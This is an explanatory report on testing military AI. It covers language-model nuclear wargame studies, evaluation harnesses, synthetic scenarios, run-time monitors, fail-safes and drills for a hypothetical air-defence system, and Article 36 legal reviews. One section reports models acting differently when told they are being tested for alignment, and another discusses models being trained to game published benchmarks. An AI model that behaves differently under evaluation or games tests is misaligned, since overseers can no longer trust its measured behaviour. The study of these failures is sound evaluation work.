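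The number of options also affected the results. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro looked escalatory when it had two choices, but mostly switched to threatening force when the researchers added that as a third. Testing only the two-option version would have led to a rather different assessment of the model.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, gave his models much more freedom. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The choices ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to simulate accidents.

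At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because of the accident rule and once because Gemini deliberately chose it. No model picked any of the eight options for making concessions. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. It also used nuclear weapons far more readily under a deadline.

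Payne's deadline result falls short of a doctrine variant because he wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios instead of adding them to otherwise identical ones. He acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of time from the rest of the story. He argues, plausibly, that each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios to make the deadline the likelier cause. Replaying each open-ended scenario with one added sentence about a deadline would test this directly.

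The CSIS and Scale AI team came closer to that design in August 2026 with *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). The team wrote 151 scenarios on nuclear policy and swapped in different countries. In the crisis scenarios, it also compared versions with and without sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and raised a nuclear strike as a possible response. Eight models answered every version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. The researchers shuffled the options each time because models can favor an option because of its place in the list. They also treated the scenario as the unit of analysis, for the same reason that Hedgerow's testers should.

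The sentences about survival and a strategic strike raised the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek's model and by about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. Changing which country the models advised had a larger effect. They threatened or used nuclear weapons in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States.

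### One model, three answers

GPT-5.2 also appears in an experiment by Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, who tested nine models on the last move of a board game. The model advises a nuclear-armed state against an opponent that cannot retaliate, and launching guarantees victory. Three studies therefore report on how the same model handles nuclear weapons:

| Study | Task | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
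|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a state through a crisis of up to 40 turns | At least once in 64% of its games |
| Jensen and colleagues, 2026 | Answer a multiple-choice question about a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | Make the final move of a game it can win by launching | 93–100% of runs, depending on language and scenario |

Some of the gap arises because a model has many chances to use a weapon in a long game but only one when answering a single question. The rules probably account for much of the rest. Touchent told the model that its leaders expected it to win. Payne's game rewarded escalation by giving territory to the side that escalated further on a given turn. The benchmark questions offered no points for any answer. Neither these figures nor their average shows how often GPT-5.2 would recommend a nuclear strike to a real government.

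A model may also give different answers to an identical question. In the nuclear benchmark, all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. On 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked a question only once could not tell whether the model would give the same answer again.

Touchent found that language alone could change whether a model launched. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese, though five other models launched nearly every time in any language. In another scenario, where its side was already winning, Claude launched in 40 per cent of English runs. That rose to 93 per cent when it was also told to write out all its analysis in English, an instruction that contains no military information.

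Testers can guard against this by running the new rules of engagement alongside a dummy change, which rewords the old rules without altering their meaning. If the rewording shifts a model's recommendations by 10 points, a shift of 12 points under the new rules is weak evidence that their content caused it. The test of Hedgerow's settings does not need this control, because a setting has no wording.

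### Models that know about the test

A model may behave differently if its instructions or the style of the questions reveal that it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, tested the simplest case. He asked 20 models how willing they would be, from 0 to 100, to order a war, and varied five facts, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. Half the time, he began the prompt with "You are tested for alignment with human values". Adding this sentence lowered average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and willingness fell for all 20 models.

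The sentence also changed which facts influenced the models most. The chance of success had the greatest influence on 17 of the models without the sentence, while civilian victims had the greatest influence on 12 with it. The models mostly gave less weight to success and public support, and Chupilkin found no clear increase in the weight they gave to civilian harm overall.

He points out that this does not establish deception. The models did not have to detect anything, because he told them, and the phrase "human values" may have worked as a plain request for restraint. A realistic test would give subtler hints. Still, the result is a good reason to follow his advice and run evaluations both with and without such cues. The same precaution should apply to crews, because operators who know that an inspector is timing them may check labels that they would accept unchecked on an ordinary night.

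### How close is this to a system in service?

Payne suggests that fear may be part of what has kept human leaders from using nuclear weapons since 1945, and that language models, which reason about nuclear war in the abstract, may not inherit that restraint. This is hard to test by comparing models with people in a wargame, because the people also know that it is a game and that nobody will die. Touchent had to present the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. His launch rates therefore measure how models play a game, and the refusals may be better evidence of how they would respond to a worried official.

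The models in these experiments were also general-purpose products. A military version might come with its own instructions, classified documents, software tools and a staff officer who edits the output. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2026 paper and want each configured system tested separately. They also defend the multiple-choice format because it lets them change one thing at a time and resembles how planners present a commander with several courses of action.

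To check whether the multiple-choice format was distorting the answers, they added "None of the above" to a sample of questions. Models chose it in 19 per cent of answers on crises and 39 per cent of answers on other nuclear topics, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. The fixed list therefore covered most of what the models would have recommended in a crisis, but less of what they would have recommended on arms control, where they proposed conditional cooperation all 14 times they rejected the list.

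Payne answers the criticism that the simulations are artificial by saying that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. He thinks simulations can help scholars explore crises if researchers first learn where model reasoning resembles human reasoning and where it differs. He also concedes that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. For a force choosing software, the experiments are most useful as a source of methods and warnings. They give strong reason to expect that a model's advice will change with its instructions, but very little basis for predicting how much a particular fielded system's advice will change.

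### The Pentagon's request for a test rig

In March 2026 the Pentagon asked industry for something closer to a test of fielded systems. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) describes the request, named MYSTIC DEPOT. It came from the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. An evaluation harness is software that puts any company's AI through the same tasks and scores it the same way. The agencies wanted one that would work on unclassified, classified and fully disconnected networks, simulate "operational stress and network degradation in a controlled, reproducible environment", and include automated red-teaming.

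The harness would have to compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together. Peck (2026) reported in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*, for Military Times, that the announcement included the question of whether teams "achieve better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone". None of the language-model experiments above measured this, although a decision-support system is supposed to be useful because a person works with it.

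The Hedgerow comparison would have six parts, because each of the three arrangements would face the same attacks once with good communications and once with messages arriving late or missing. Suppose that with good communications the crew alone stops 60 of 100 drones, automatic mode stops 85, and the crew using Hedgerow's recommendations stops 80. Automatic mode stops the most drones, but if it also launched at nine civilian objects and the crew using recommendations launched at two, most commanders would prefer the crew using recommendations. The agencies would have to agree on what counts as a better outcome before running the test, because otherwise a supplier could pick the measure that makes its product look best.

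Companies had until 24 March to respond, less than two weeks after the request came out. Both news reports predate that deadline, so they do not show what the agencies received or bought.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argues in *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* that the Pentagon should make benchmarks a formal part of test and evaluation, to expose weak systems and risky behaviour before deployment. A standard test harness would make that practical. But buyers could mistake a score on one subject for a measure of good judgement in general. In the nuclear benchmark, for example, GLM and Gemini both refused to cooperate on arms control about 70 per cent of the time, yet only GLM was among the most forceful models in a crisis.

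### Invented places, forces and data

Realistic scenarios can be sensitive. A faithful simulation of an air base would contain its layout, its radar range and the orders its crew follows. Testers who want to share a scenario with allies, universities or the public can build a synthetic one, with a made-up place, forces and data.

The invented scenario has to preserve the relationships that make the problem difficult. For Hedgerow, the difficulty is that the town is close to the airstrip and there is too little time to review every object. The coastline, the runway's direction and the name of the enemy can change. The drones need believable speeds, which the testers can take from commercial products instead of intelligence reports. They should generate the sensor data from general physics, because a lightly altered recording from the real radar could still reveal the radar's range. Before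 release, they could ask somebody who knows the region but did not help write the scenario to guess which base it came from.

Some realism disappears in the process. Generated radar data tends to be cleaner than real data, so a classifier may do better on it than it would on the base. With language models, the behaviour under test can disappear too. The gap between the advice given to North Korea and to the United States would not have appeared in a game between two invented countries. In a smaller sample of answers from the same benchmark, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. An invented country has no such policy unless the scenario's writer supplies one.

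Payne gave his two states fictional names but based them loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, so that the AI models could draw on what they had learned about real crises. He answers the possible objection that this prompted them to act out the Cold War by noting that each model kept its own style whichever side it played, and that models given identical descriptions behaved very differently. These differences make it unlikely that the setting dictated the results, though it could still have pushed all three models towards nuclear threats.

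A force can measure how much the invented details in a shared scenario distort the results by running the same doctrine variant on a secret version with the real terrain and recorded data. If the broad rule raises the share of improper recommendations by 12 points in the invented version and 11 in the real one, the shared scenario is a fair substitute for studying that question. If the real figure is 30, outsiders who rely on the invented version will badly underestimate the risk.

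Developers can also train later models to pass published scenarios, a weakness shared by the datasets planned after the medical chatbot pilot. Jensen and colleagues withheld most of their 2025 questions for this reason. For the 2026 benchmark they published all the scenarios, prompts and answers, which lets anyone check the work but makes the questions less reliable as a test of future models. In its request, the Pentagon asked bidders to plan for "gaming resistance". Testers could, for example, keep a second set of scenarios, written to the same pattern, unpublished and look for models that do noticeably better on the public set.

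## How are fail-safes designed and rehearsed?

Red teams and simulations will miss some faults, so designers must also decide what a weapon does when part of it fails. If Hedgerow's cameras fail during an attack, the system could stop launching, carry on with radar alone, or hand every decision to the operator. The designers choose the least dangerous of these as the fail-safe, and drills test whether it works in time.

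### What the American rules require

Under the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09, a weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. The Department of Defense applies this rule to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The rule would bind Hedgerow even if the system were exempt from senior approval.

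Operators must also be able to stop the weapon. The controls must show the system's status and come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. An operator-supervised weapon, such as Hedgerow in automatic mode, must let its operator step in "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The directive does not specify a time in seconds, so each programme must work out its own.

The directive also requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. Such engagements include any use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, and unacceptable harm to bystanders. The glossary defines minimising as reducing the risk to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives", so designers cannot satisfy the requirement with a weapon that never fires.

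No successor to this text appears to be public, although the White House's deadline for updating it passed on 3 September 2026. By law, the defence secretary must notify the defence committees in Congress of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. If the update was issued on the day of the deadline, the committees should have heard by 3 October, but the public may find out later.

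Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth in June to ask how he would manage the risks if a new version of the existing directive shortened testing or curtailed human judgment. In the letter, he credits the directive with ensuring that weapons are "geographically delimited in use" and "allow for termination". The directive's text is somewhat looser, since it sets no geographic boundary and leaves the area to the commander's intentions. Congress may write firmer rules. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that a defence bill approved by a Senate committee on 10 June would create a legal framework that stresses human judgment, though the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

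### Losing contact

A weapon controlled by radio needs a rule for what to do when the link fails. The most cautious rule is to break off and return, or to come down somewhere harmless. A less cautious rule lets the weapon finish attacking a target that a person has already chosen. Tan's example is the Switchblade 600, an American drone that dives into its target. Early versions could keep pursuing a selected target after losing the link. Russia's V2U is at the far end of this range, since it can reportedly find, select and attack targets with no operator, including where radio control is impossible.

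The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they would not select new targets if communications failed. The 2023 version omits this rule, but its definitions have much the same effect, because a weapon designed to pick its own targets after losing its link counts as autonomous. A weapon without a link also cannot receive further input, so if it strays outside the intended time or area, the only option under the directive is to end the engagement.

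Commanders have a reason to dislike the cautious rule that a drone should return home when its radio fails. If every drone followed it, an enemy with a good jammer could force them all to leave. Lethal autonomous weapons are intended partly for use where communications are poor or absent, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists this expected ability among their purposes.

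Hedgerow's operator sits in a cabin connected to the launcher by cable and radio. In normal mode, the launcher needs the operator's approval to fire, so nothing launches if the connection breaks. In automatic mode, the launcher could keep firing after the connection broke, but the operator could no longer intervene. Hedgerow would then arguably no longer be operator-supervised and lose its exemption from senior approval. The safer design blocks automatic launches once the connection has been lost for a short time.

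### Limits on area and time

A geographic limit keeps a weapon away from places its commander has ruled out, and it needs a safety margin. Suppose one of Hedgerow's interceptors is flying towards the town at 60 metres per second, and a stop command takes 3 seconds to work. The interceptor travels 180 metres in that time. If its estimated position may also be wrong by 50 metres and debris can scatter another 150, the permitted zone must end at least 380 metres short of the nearest house. The town begins 2,000 metres from the fence, so the zone can extend no more than 1,620 metres from the fence in that direction.

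Time limits are meant to stop weapons from acting on outdated decisions. Tan describes a swarm of drones sent to attack a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The drones may still be inside the area the commander approved, but it is unclear whether a lone tank there belongs to the formation the commander selected. If the approval expired after ten minutes, someone would have to check the target again.

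For Hedgerow, the commander could allow automatic mode for 20 minutes at a time. After that, the system would return to normal mode unless the commander renewed the permission. This protects against the crew forgetting to switch automatic mode off after an attack, which may be more likely than any unusual software failure.

### A monitor that can overrule the classifier

Area and time limits work only if something enforces them. Engineers can use a run-time monitor, a separate program that checks the system's actions while it operates. When the learned component proposes an action, the monitor compares it with a few written rules and, if the action breaks one, blocks it or switches to a simpler backup. Computer scientists developed a version of this arrangement, called Simplex, in the 1990s. The arrangement is attractive because engineers can read and test the monitor by ordinary methods,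 even if nobody can fully explain the component it checks.

The monitor can only enforce rules that engineers know how to write. They can use a map and some geometry to write a rule against launching when the interceptor could come down on the town. But a rule against launching at a farmer's drone requires a way to recognise one, which is the problem the classifier was supposed to solve.

The monitor also has to be separate from the classifier it checks. Suppose Hedgerow's classifier labels 1 light aircraft in 100 as a drone, and the monitor, tested on its own, fails to block 1 wrongful launch in 50. If the two fail independently, Hedgerow launches at 1 light aircraft in 5,000. But if both rely on the same cameras, fog may cause both to fail at once. At worst, the monitor misses every aircraft that the classifier mislabels, and the rate stays at 1 in 100. Testers therefore need to measure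 how often the two fail together, because multiplying their separate error rates can make the pair look fifty times safer than it is.

The best-known flight-tested fail-safe is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force developed with NASA and Lockheed Martin and began fielding on F-16 fighters in 2014. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it up and then returns control to the pilot. The Air Force credits it with saving several pilots, including some who had lost consciousness.

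Its designers put doing no harm first, then not impeding the pilot, and then avoiding collisions. Avoiding collisions came last because pilots who fly low on purpose would not accept a system that kept interfering. The success is encouraging, but this monitor had a relatively easy job because it supervises a human pilot and the terrain it helps avoid is stationary. Hedgerow's monitor would have to supervise a learned classifier while an enemy tried to defeat both the classifier and the monitor.

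### Abort and manual control

An abort control lets the operator stop an engagement. Before launch, it only has to keep the launcher locked. After launch, it has to make the interceptor turn away or destroy itself over an area where the debris will not hit anyone. An abort that would be harmless at one moment could drop debris on a road two seconds later, so Hedgerow needs separate procedures for aborts before and after launch.

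Stopping the system may leave the crew to do its job by hand. To take over, an operator has to work out what the system was doing, which objects are still dangerous and which controls still work. An operator who has watched a screen for three hours may need longer for this than one who has been choosing targets all along, and may also be out of practice because the automation normally does the work.

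Published flight tests offer only limited evidence about such handovers. In 2022 and 2023, DARPA and the US Air Force let AI programs fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, on 21 test flights, some of which included mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could take control, but DARPA reported that they never needed to switch the AI off during the dogfights. The dogfights therefore provide only weak evidence about the fail-safe, though they are good evidence about the flying. Test pilots with their hands near the controls are also much more prepared to take over than a crew at the end of a night shift.

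Operators may have less time to act in future. The revised US targeting doctrine anticipates that AI will "increase the tempo of operations", according to NDTV. An abort button that works at today's pace may then be too slow, and protection would depend more on monitors and on limits set in advance.

### When stopping is dangerous

An air defence system that shuts down during an attack leaves the people behind it exposed, unlike a factory robot, which is usually safest when it stands still. In the invented test from the previous section, automatic mode stopped 85 of 100 drones, the crew approving recommendations stopped 80, and the crew alone stopped 60. If automatic mode fails, switching to crew approval lets through 5 more drones in every 100, switching to the crew alone lets through 25 more, and shutting off every defence lets through 85 more.

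The smallest step down is not always the right one. If the classifier has failed, its recommendations are as unreliable as its automatic launches, and the crew should work without them. If the cameras have failed, the operator cannot look at an object before approving a launch, so approval adds little protection. The right step also depends on the threat. A full stop poses almost no risk to the base on a quiet afternoon with light aircraft about, but it would be very dangerous with forty drones heading for the barracks.

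Designers can list the operating states and the permitted moves between them, which the directive calls a state transition matrix. Hedgerow would have four states: automatic, operator approval, crew alone and off. A sensible rule would let the software move to a less automated state by itself but require a person to move it back. The designers could add different fallbacks for quiet and busy days, but each exception gives the crew more to remember when an alarm sounds.

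An enemy who cannot beat Hedgerow may try to make it shut itself down. The White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system on which American forces depend. Read literally, this covers both a supplier's remote off switch and a fail-safe that an enemy can trigger at will. Designers can make such an attack less rewarding by having the system switch to a more limited mode instead of shutting down, and by making recovery quick. They can also require two independent signs of a fault before a full stop, although the system will then react more slowly to real faults. Forces have good reason to keep the exact trigger conditions secret.

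### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq War, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. An American F-16 later fired on a Patriot radar that had been tracking it, but no one was hurt. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

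The British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found several causes. Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its criteria for such missiles were broad because they covered missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq was known to have. Friendly aircraft carry equipment that answers a coded radio query, but the equipment on the Tornado had probably lost power, so the battery got no reply. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which left the crew with a limited picture of the airspace.

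The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They were fully trained, but their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had focused more on general threats than on recognising false alarms. They believed a missile was coming at them and followed their self-defence rules of engagement. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

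Almost every fail-safe described above had some counterpart in that battery. People made the decision to fire and could have held back. The coded query was an independent check on the software's label, but a friendly aircraft with broken equipment would be as silent as an enemy, so the check failed in a way that made firing more likely. A working link to headquarters might have brought a warning, yet the battery was allowed to fight without a full link. Each weakness might have been survivable by itself, but together they left the crew with a wrong label, no contrary evidence and a habit of believing the machine.

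In a report released in 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot system a success against missiles but noted that it operated largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust the software. Such reliance on automation suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights among about 60 Patriot units. That created millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a one-in-a-million error would be expected to happen at least once.

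The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training. The British findings make the training seem especially important. The crew that fired on the Tornado already had control, and an extra approval button would probably not have saved the aircraft if they had learned to press it quickly.

### A drill for Hedgerow

Testers begin a drill by choosing a fault. Hedgerow's testers might freeze the camera picture, so that the screen keeps showing an empty sky while the classifier works from an old image. This tests the crew better than a blank screen, which anyone would notice. Before the drill, the testers write down which state Hedgerow should reach and how soon. In this case, it should block automatic launches.

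The test team then makes the setting safe. It replaces the launcher with a dummy, keeps the interceptors in storage, and tells the airstrip's staff about the exercise. One member only watches for real danger and can end the drill with a separate switch. The crew knows that drills take place, but not which shift will have one or what will go wrong.

Instruments record when the fault starts, when the operator presses stop, when the command reaches the launcher and when the launcher locks. It is harder to establish when the operator noticed the problem. The team can ask operators to call out as soon as something looks wrong, or track their gaze with a camera. Without this measurement, the team cannot tell whether a slow response came from a poor alarm or from an operator who noticed the problem but hesitated, and the two need very different fixes.

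Some runs must contain no fault, so that testers can count unnecessary stops. If they counted only late and missed stops, a crew that pressed the button immediately in every run would get a perfect score. Suppose a crew faces 20 runs with the frozen picture and 30 normal ones. It stops Hedgerow in time in 17 of the 20, stops it late in 2, and misses the fault in 1. It also stops Hedgerow unnecessarily in 3 of the 30 normal runs.

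Unnecessary stops matter more in service than in a drill because real faults are rarer. If the fault appeared in 10 of 1,000 attacks, this crew would make eight or nine timely stops and 99 unnecessary ones. The commander might accept that if a stop only meant returning to operator approval, but it would be hard to accept if each stop left the base undefended.

In the debrief, before showing the operators the recordings, the team asks them what they saw and believed during the drill, since people who already know the answer tend to remember having suspected it. If an operator noticed a frozen picture but assumed somebody else had reported it, the procedure has a fault. Operators are more likely to admit this if the debrief does not affect their careers. The team then repeats the drill with another crew, using the same equipment and the same fault. If both crews are slow at the same point,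 the equipment or the procedure is probably to blame.

### Thirteen seconds

Suppose that, once the picture freezes, Hedgerow can launch at a wrongly labelled object after 10 seconds. In the first drill, the operator takes 4 seconds to detect the fault and 6 to decide what to do. The stop command takes 2 seconds to reach the launcher, which needs 1 second to lock. The total is 13 seconds, so the interceptor has been in the air for 3 seconds by the time the launcher locks. The testers consider several changes, with these invented results in seconds:

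| Change | Detection | Decision | Transmission | Execution | Total | Time allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 10 | Fails |
| Faster link | 4 | 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 11.5 | 10 | Fails |
| Clearer alarm | 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 10 | Fails, with no margin |
| Standing order to stop first and investigate afterwards | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 10 | Passes |
| Clearer alarm and standing order | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 10 | Passes |
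| Monitor at the launcher that stops it automatically | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | Passes |
| Five-second delay before every automatic launch | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 15 | Passes |

Each change that passes has a drawback. The standing order will produce more wrong stops, because the operator no longer takes time to check. The monitor will also cause some wrong stops, and nobody can veto them before they happen. The delay gives everyone longer to think, but a drone flying at 20 metres per second gets 100 metres closer in the extra 5 seconds.

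An average below 10 seconds is not enough either, because individual response times vary. Suppose they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. With the standing order alone, the average is 9 seconds, and the crew would be late about one time in four. Adding the clearer alarm lowers the average to 6 seconds, and the crew would be late less than one time in 200. The second figure is probably optimistic, because real operators are sometimes busy with other tasks, such as answering the telephone, and very late responses are probably more common than a bell curve predicts.

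The testers still have to check the improved design in new drills. By the same reasoning as for the 300 range trials, after 20 drills without a late stop the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit to 5 per cent would take 59 drills without a late stop. If one crew ran all 59, the results would mostly measure how well that crew had learned the drill. Spreading the drills over every shift, with different faults and some runs without a fault, would better show how the people likely to be on duty would perform. The crews would need to rehearse again after a software update that changes the alarms or the timing.

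## What does a legal review ask, and in what order?

Drills can show whether Hedgerow's crew can stop it in time, but not whether the state may lawfully use it. Lawyers decide that in the legal review required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. They must check the weapon against the Protocol and every other international rule that binds the state.

During the treaty negotiations, some governments proposed an international body to judge new weapons. The idea won little support, according to *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), a post by weapons law specialists Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja for the Lieber Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point. States therefore review their own weapons, and the treaty lets them choose the method.

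The duty applies in peacetime and war, whenever a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a weapon. Buchan (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that a light review is enough while a state is only exploring an idea, but that development usually calls for a more intensive one. A state that buys a finished weapon must do its own review even if the seller or an ally has already done one, since the buyer may have joined different treaties or plan to use the weapon differently. By adoption, when the weapon enters service, the lawyers may only have to confirm their earlier findings.

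If Hedgerow's classifier had begun as a police product for spotting drones over football stadiums, the duty to review it would begin when the defence ministry identified a military use. Starting the review early also saves money, because a limit on automatic mode is much cheaper to add before the engineers have built the launcher around that mode.

### Who has to comply

More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but the United States and Israel are not. Article 36 would still bind them if it reflected customary international law, which arises when states widely follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Buchan finds some support for the view that it does in the treaty's wide participation and in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states had already agreed to a duty of review.

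He also identifies two problems. First, fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews, a shortfall that a later section examines. Second, the practice of states outside the treaty matters most, because a party may review its weapons only because the treaty requires it. The United States and Israel are the only non-parties known to conduct reviews, and the United States has said that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel calls reviews the best way to ensure that a state uses only lawful means of warfare, but does not say that custom requires them. On this evidence, the case for a customary duty looks weak.

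*SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey of nine countries for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, dates the American policy to 1974, three years before the Protocol. The policy is meant to keep new weapons consistent with American law and with the treaties and customary law that already bind the United States. A state outside the Protocol can still break those other rules, so it has reason to review an interceptor before buying 500 of them.

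Both countries may also have a duty to review military AI under Common Article 1 of the four Geneva Conventions, which commits states "to respect and to ensure respect" for the law of armed conflict. Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, argue that a state that fields a military AI system without checking whether it can use the system lawfully has failed to take a reasonable step to prevent violations. Common Article 1 does not mention weapons, so this duty could cover other equipment and continue after fielding. Buchan agrees that the article requires reviews, but thinks that they need only happen before fielding and need only consider the law of armed conflict. If Goussac and Liivoja are right about equipment and Buchan is right about timing and rules, the duty covers more kinds of equipment than Article 36 but fewer stages of development and fewer rules.

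### Is it a weapon, means or method of warfare?

Reviewers first ask whether Article 36 covers the item, because the review can end there if it doesn't. A new tactical radio, for instance, may fall outside Article 36. British lawyers then write what the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* calls a "non-review", in which they record the decision and check whether the radio alters other equipment enough to require a review of that equipment.

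A weapon is an instrument for carrying out attacks, and the law counts violence in defence as an attack, so Hedgerow's interceptor is a weapon even though it only protects a base. A means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to fight. The definition Buchan quotes mentions only "offensive capability", while Germany's includes defence. A method of warfare is a planned way of using weapons, such as attacking with swarms of drones, not the tactics a unit chooses on the day.

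Reviewers can find it hard to decide which components count as part of a weapon. The Netherlands and Switzerland say that reviewers of a missile system must consider a targeting sensor that forms a critical part of it. Buchan treats the whole of Iron Dome, Israel's air defence system, as one weapon system because an unbroken chain runs from identifying a rocket to firing at it. Hedgerow has the same chain in automatic mode. In normal mode the operator's approval interrupts the chain, but by Buchan's reasoning the classifier is still at least a means of warfare, since the operator acts on its labels.

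### Is it new or changed?

A weapon already used elsewhere can still be new to the state that buys it. At a 2016 round table co-hosted by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and described in the ICRC's *Legal review of new weapons*, a Belgian defence lawyer said that her country reviews everything "not yet in the Belgian arsenal", as well as weapons modified in a way that changes their function.

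Governments differ on how much a system must change before it needs another review. British policy is to review a system again after "any change" in its use or capability, while the Australian Department of Defence requires reviews of "materially modified" weapons. Buchan prefers the material standard. He would require a new review if software that guards a state's own networks gained the ability to pursue attackers into their networks, but not if engineers made a drone lighter to save fuel.

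Lawyers have already had to deal with this problem in cyber operations, where units often rewrite their tools for each target. Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), suggest borrowing the test in the Tallinn Manual, an expert guide to the law of cyber operations. Under that test, "significant changes" trigger a new review and "minor changes" that do not affect the tool's operational effects don't. They admit that the boundary is hard to define, and a retrained classifier would be as awkward to place here as under Hegseth's "material change" rule. (When a fielded system needs another review is the subject of a later section.)

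Buchan thinks a state must repeat its review of a weapon when the state's international obligations change, for example by joining a new treaty, even if the weapon itself has not changed.

### Does a specific ban apply?

It makes sense to check whether a treaty bans a weapon outright before studying its performance, because the accuracy of a banned weapon is irrelevant. Norway's reviewers check categories such as chemical weapons, anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions and expanding ammunition. Which bans apply depends on the state. New Zealand has joined the treaty against cluster munitions, whereas the United States had only its own policy on them when Boulanin and Verbruggen wrote.

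Vestner and Borgesano found no ban on AI systems in treaties or customary law as of December 2025, though older rules can still apply to software. In their example, a cyber device that causes harm when somebody performs an innocuous act could count as a booby trap and be restricted as one.

New rules on autonomous weapons may follow. States agreed on basic elements of a definition in September 2026, ahead of a November review conference in Geneva, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026). On 3 December the ICRC was still calling for a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people, in its blog post *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), so the conference apparently did not produce one. Such a ban would probably not cover Hedgerow, whose targets are uncrewed drones.

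Some states also consider law that is not yet in force. Norway takes account of rules it expects to enter into force soon, and New Zealand considers likely developments in the law of armed conflict. Buchan regards this as sensible policy that Article 36 does not require. The practice keeps a state from spending ten years on a weapon it must then scrap.

### Is it indiscriminate, or does it cause unnecessary suffering?

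A weapon that no treaty names may still break a general rule. One such rule forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, which a force cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects it cannot limit to that objective. At the ICRC round table, speakers said reviewers should consider how accurate and reliable the targeting mechanism is, how large an area the weapon affects, and whether its users can control the effects in time and space. Vestner and Borgesano give the example of a cyber tool that attacks everyone who visits a website, whether or not they are fighters, which is indiscriminate however well it works.

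Hedgerow would probably pass. It can direct an interceptor at one drone, and in the invented figures used earlier, the debris falls within 150 metres. An occasional wrong label does not make it indiscriminate by nature, just as an occasional miss does not make a rifle indiscriminate. A classifier that only guessed could make it indiscriminate, but the law does not set an error rate at which that happens.

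Another general rule forbids weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. It protects people, so whether a weapon breaks it depends on the weapon's expected use. Buchan explains that a reviewer could allow an autonomous incendiary weapon against empty vehicles and buildings but forbid its use against personnel. The rule has little bearing on Hedgerow as long as its targets are uncrewed. Belgium and Norway also ask whether a weapon would cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment.

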